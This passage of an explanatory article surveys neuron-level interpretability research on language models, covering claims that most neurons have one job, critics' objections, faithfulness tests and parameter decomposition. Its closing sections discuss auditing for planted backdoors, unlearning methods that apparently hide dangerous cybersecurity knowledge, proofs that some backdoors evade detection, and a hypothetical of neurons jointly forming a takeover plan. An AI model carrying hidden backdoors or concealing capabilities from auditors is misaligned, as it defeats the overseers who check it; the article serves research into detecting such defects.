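Cammarata's experiments with new versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence against superposition than one neuron is. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones have broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several. If superposition were right, each neuron in a smaller network should instead respond to more unrelated things. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. With later design improvements, but the same size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of them are. Engineers may therefore be able to make some networks more readable without making them less capable, though Cammarata himself judged what counts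 as readable.

Cammarata thinks language models are similar. Their neurons can have a strong positive or strong negative output, and he counts these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion coefficients, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things turn out to follow chains of association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded to "pr" and also to seemingly random characters in web addresses. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's explanation that those characters contain words with "pr" when decoded.

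### What the critics dispute

Someone who chooses a category after seeing the examples can nearly always find one that fits. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Other researchers still treat mixed neurons as common. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do so in *NeuronScope*, which uses a team of AI agents to explain these neurons.

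Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on where he sets the thresholds, especially for weak responses. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and someone could count these responses as one function or several.

Enthusiasts compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI had managed to interpret in 2023. As thezvi points out, the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since re-examined that model with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Comparing 70% with 1.7% is fairer and still shows a large improvement, but the standard for counting a neuron as understood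 may also have changed.

Nanda also objects that even if every neuron had one clear meaning, studying neurons one at a time could miss what they do together. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself, yet form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a behaviour can depend on hundreds of neurons at once. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports an estimate from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. It also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch.

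### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Some of the best evidence about combinations predates the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured this preference, m, as the difference between the two words' scores.

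They then kept a small group of neurons C as it was and set all the others to their average values, so that these no longer carried information about the sentence. The group's faithfulness is

(m with only C intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

Suppose the full model's preference for "are" is 4 points, and a model with every neuron averaged has no preference. If the group alone gives 3.8 points, its faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging only the group. If the preference does not disappear, other neurons must be able to do the same job.

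About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. This group was about as small as those that sparse autoencoders produce. Earlier researchers missed this partly because they measured a layer after it had mixed its neurons' values together. Measuring before the mixing made the groups about 100 times smaller.

In a harder task, the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the separate steps and could change the answer by changing those neurons. Such a result helps an engineer work out which step went wrong. But the verb test used four simple sentence patterns, with 40 test pairs for each. Its results explain how the model chooses between two verb forms in those patterns, but not how it understands the sentence.

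### Predicting when a neuron fires

The best way to answer the objection that descriptions of neurons are too loose is to write a description down and test it on new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, does this using a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

They first checked whether weak responses matter by removing the weakest 92.2% of responses in the model's experts, which raised its prediction error by 2.9%. Bushnaq's comparison for sparse autoencoders suggests that even a modest rise in error can correspond to a large loss of training. Still, the result shows that the model's predictions depend mostly on strong responses, which are the ones people can describe best.

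AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random passages. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but an alarm based on them would give mostly false positives for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the second model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

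In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based only on its description. In passages where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired. A model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, so the descriptions hold for at least some new inputs. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

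In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute rather than what activates them. A neuron multiplies its response by a fixed vector and adds the result to the vector that later layers receive. One neuron contributes the word "John" both in text about the author of the fourth Gospel and in unrelated text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

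### Taking the coefficients apart

Descriptions of neurons leave out the attention steps, which have no neurons of this kind. Bushnaq and others at Goodfire have worked on the coefficients themselves, first in a 2025 paper on "parameter decomposition" and then in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. The idea is to split a table of coefficients into simple pieces of which any one input needs only a few. For example, the table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two pieces:

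piece 1: rows (2, 2) and (2, 2)

piece 2: rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

For the input (1, 1), piece 1 gives (4, 4) and piece 2 gives (0, 0). All four coefficients in the original table affect the result, but deleting piece 2 doesn't change it. In a real network, a computer searches for a set of pieces from which as many as possible can be deleted without harming the result.

The pieces must add up to the original table, so the method does not replace the network with a less accurate copy, as a sparse autoencoder does. But researchers still have to find out what each piece does, and a piece that was inactive on every input they tried could become active on another.

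### What the percentages count

The figures for different methods are easy to mix up:

| Work | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 95% of the variation in scores | Every possible input to a tiny network |
| Arora and colleagues | Nearly all of the preference between two verb forms | Four sentence patterns |
| Tigges and colleagues | 73% of the repairable damage | Strong responses of single neurons |
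| Cammarata | About 90% with one main job | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B |

Only the first comes close to explaining a whole network. Cammarata's 90% is a count of parts and doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour people can predict from them. If 10% of neurons lack a single clear job, a typical group of 200 would contain about 20 of them. Hilton's estimate is therefore less of a contradiction than it looks, because someone can know what most parts respond to and still understand very little of what they do together.

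### What an engineer could use

Understanding how a module works is a different task from showing that it behaves correctly. Solvers proved facts about the ACAS Xu networks even though nobody had worked out how those networks computed their answers. The five cosines explain the adding network convincingly, but they only approximate its scores, so they don't prove that it always adds correctly. For this network, an engineer can check that by running all 12,769 pairs.

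Nobody can test a language model on every input, so an engineer would most like to know the range of inputs on which it works. Current methods of reading the inside of a network do not provide this. Researchers derive a neuron's description from text they ran through the model, so the description has many of the same gaps as a test set. No method combines these descriptions into a list of the questions that the whole model will answer correctly.

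Reading neurons can help researchers find the conditions under which a network fails. Someone who knows that a neuron in a car detector detects V shapes can test the detector on pictures of pool tables, which random street photographs would hardly ever include. If a language model names the wrong state capital, tracing the neurons involved can suggest whether it got the state wrong or only the capital. For routine monitoring, though, reading neurons is usually not the best method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

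Reading a network's internals may help most with side effects, such as a habit that a module picked up in further training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in its base model, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. Shone and Dunlap also applied the method to backdoors and to preferences passed on through unrelated data. In models that had supposedly "unlearned" dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, they found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which a buyer who tested only the models' answers could easily have missed.

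The comparison requires the base model, so a supplier's record of origin is useful here too. Better tools may not prevent the comparison from missing some backdoors, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some networks no efficient method can find one, even with every coefficient available. Finding defects that researchers planted for study does not show that an auditor would find one that a skilled attacker designed to survive inspection.

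When engineers join modules through internal vectors, they also need to know what one module may send to another. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a model. If this also holds for experts trained from a common base, as in FlexOlmo, engineers could label much of what each expert adds to the shared vector. They could then notice if a new version of a law expert started adding something about medicine. But the labels would only record what the expert has sent so far, so engineers would still need to restrict its output or add a check between the modules to limit what it can send.
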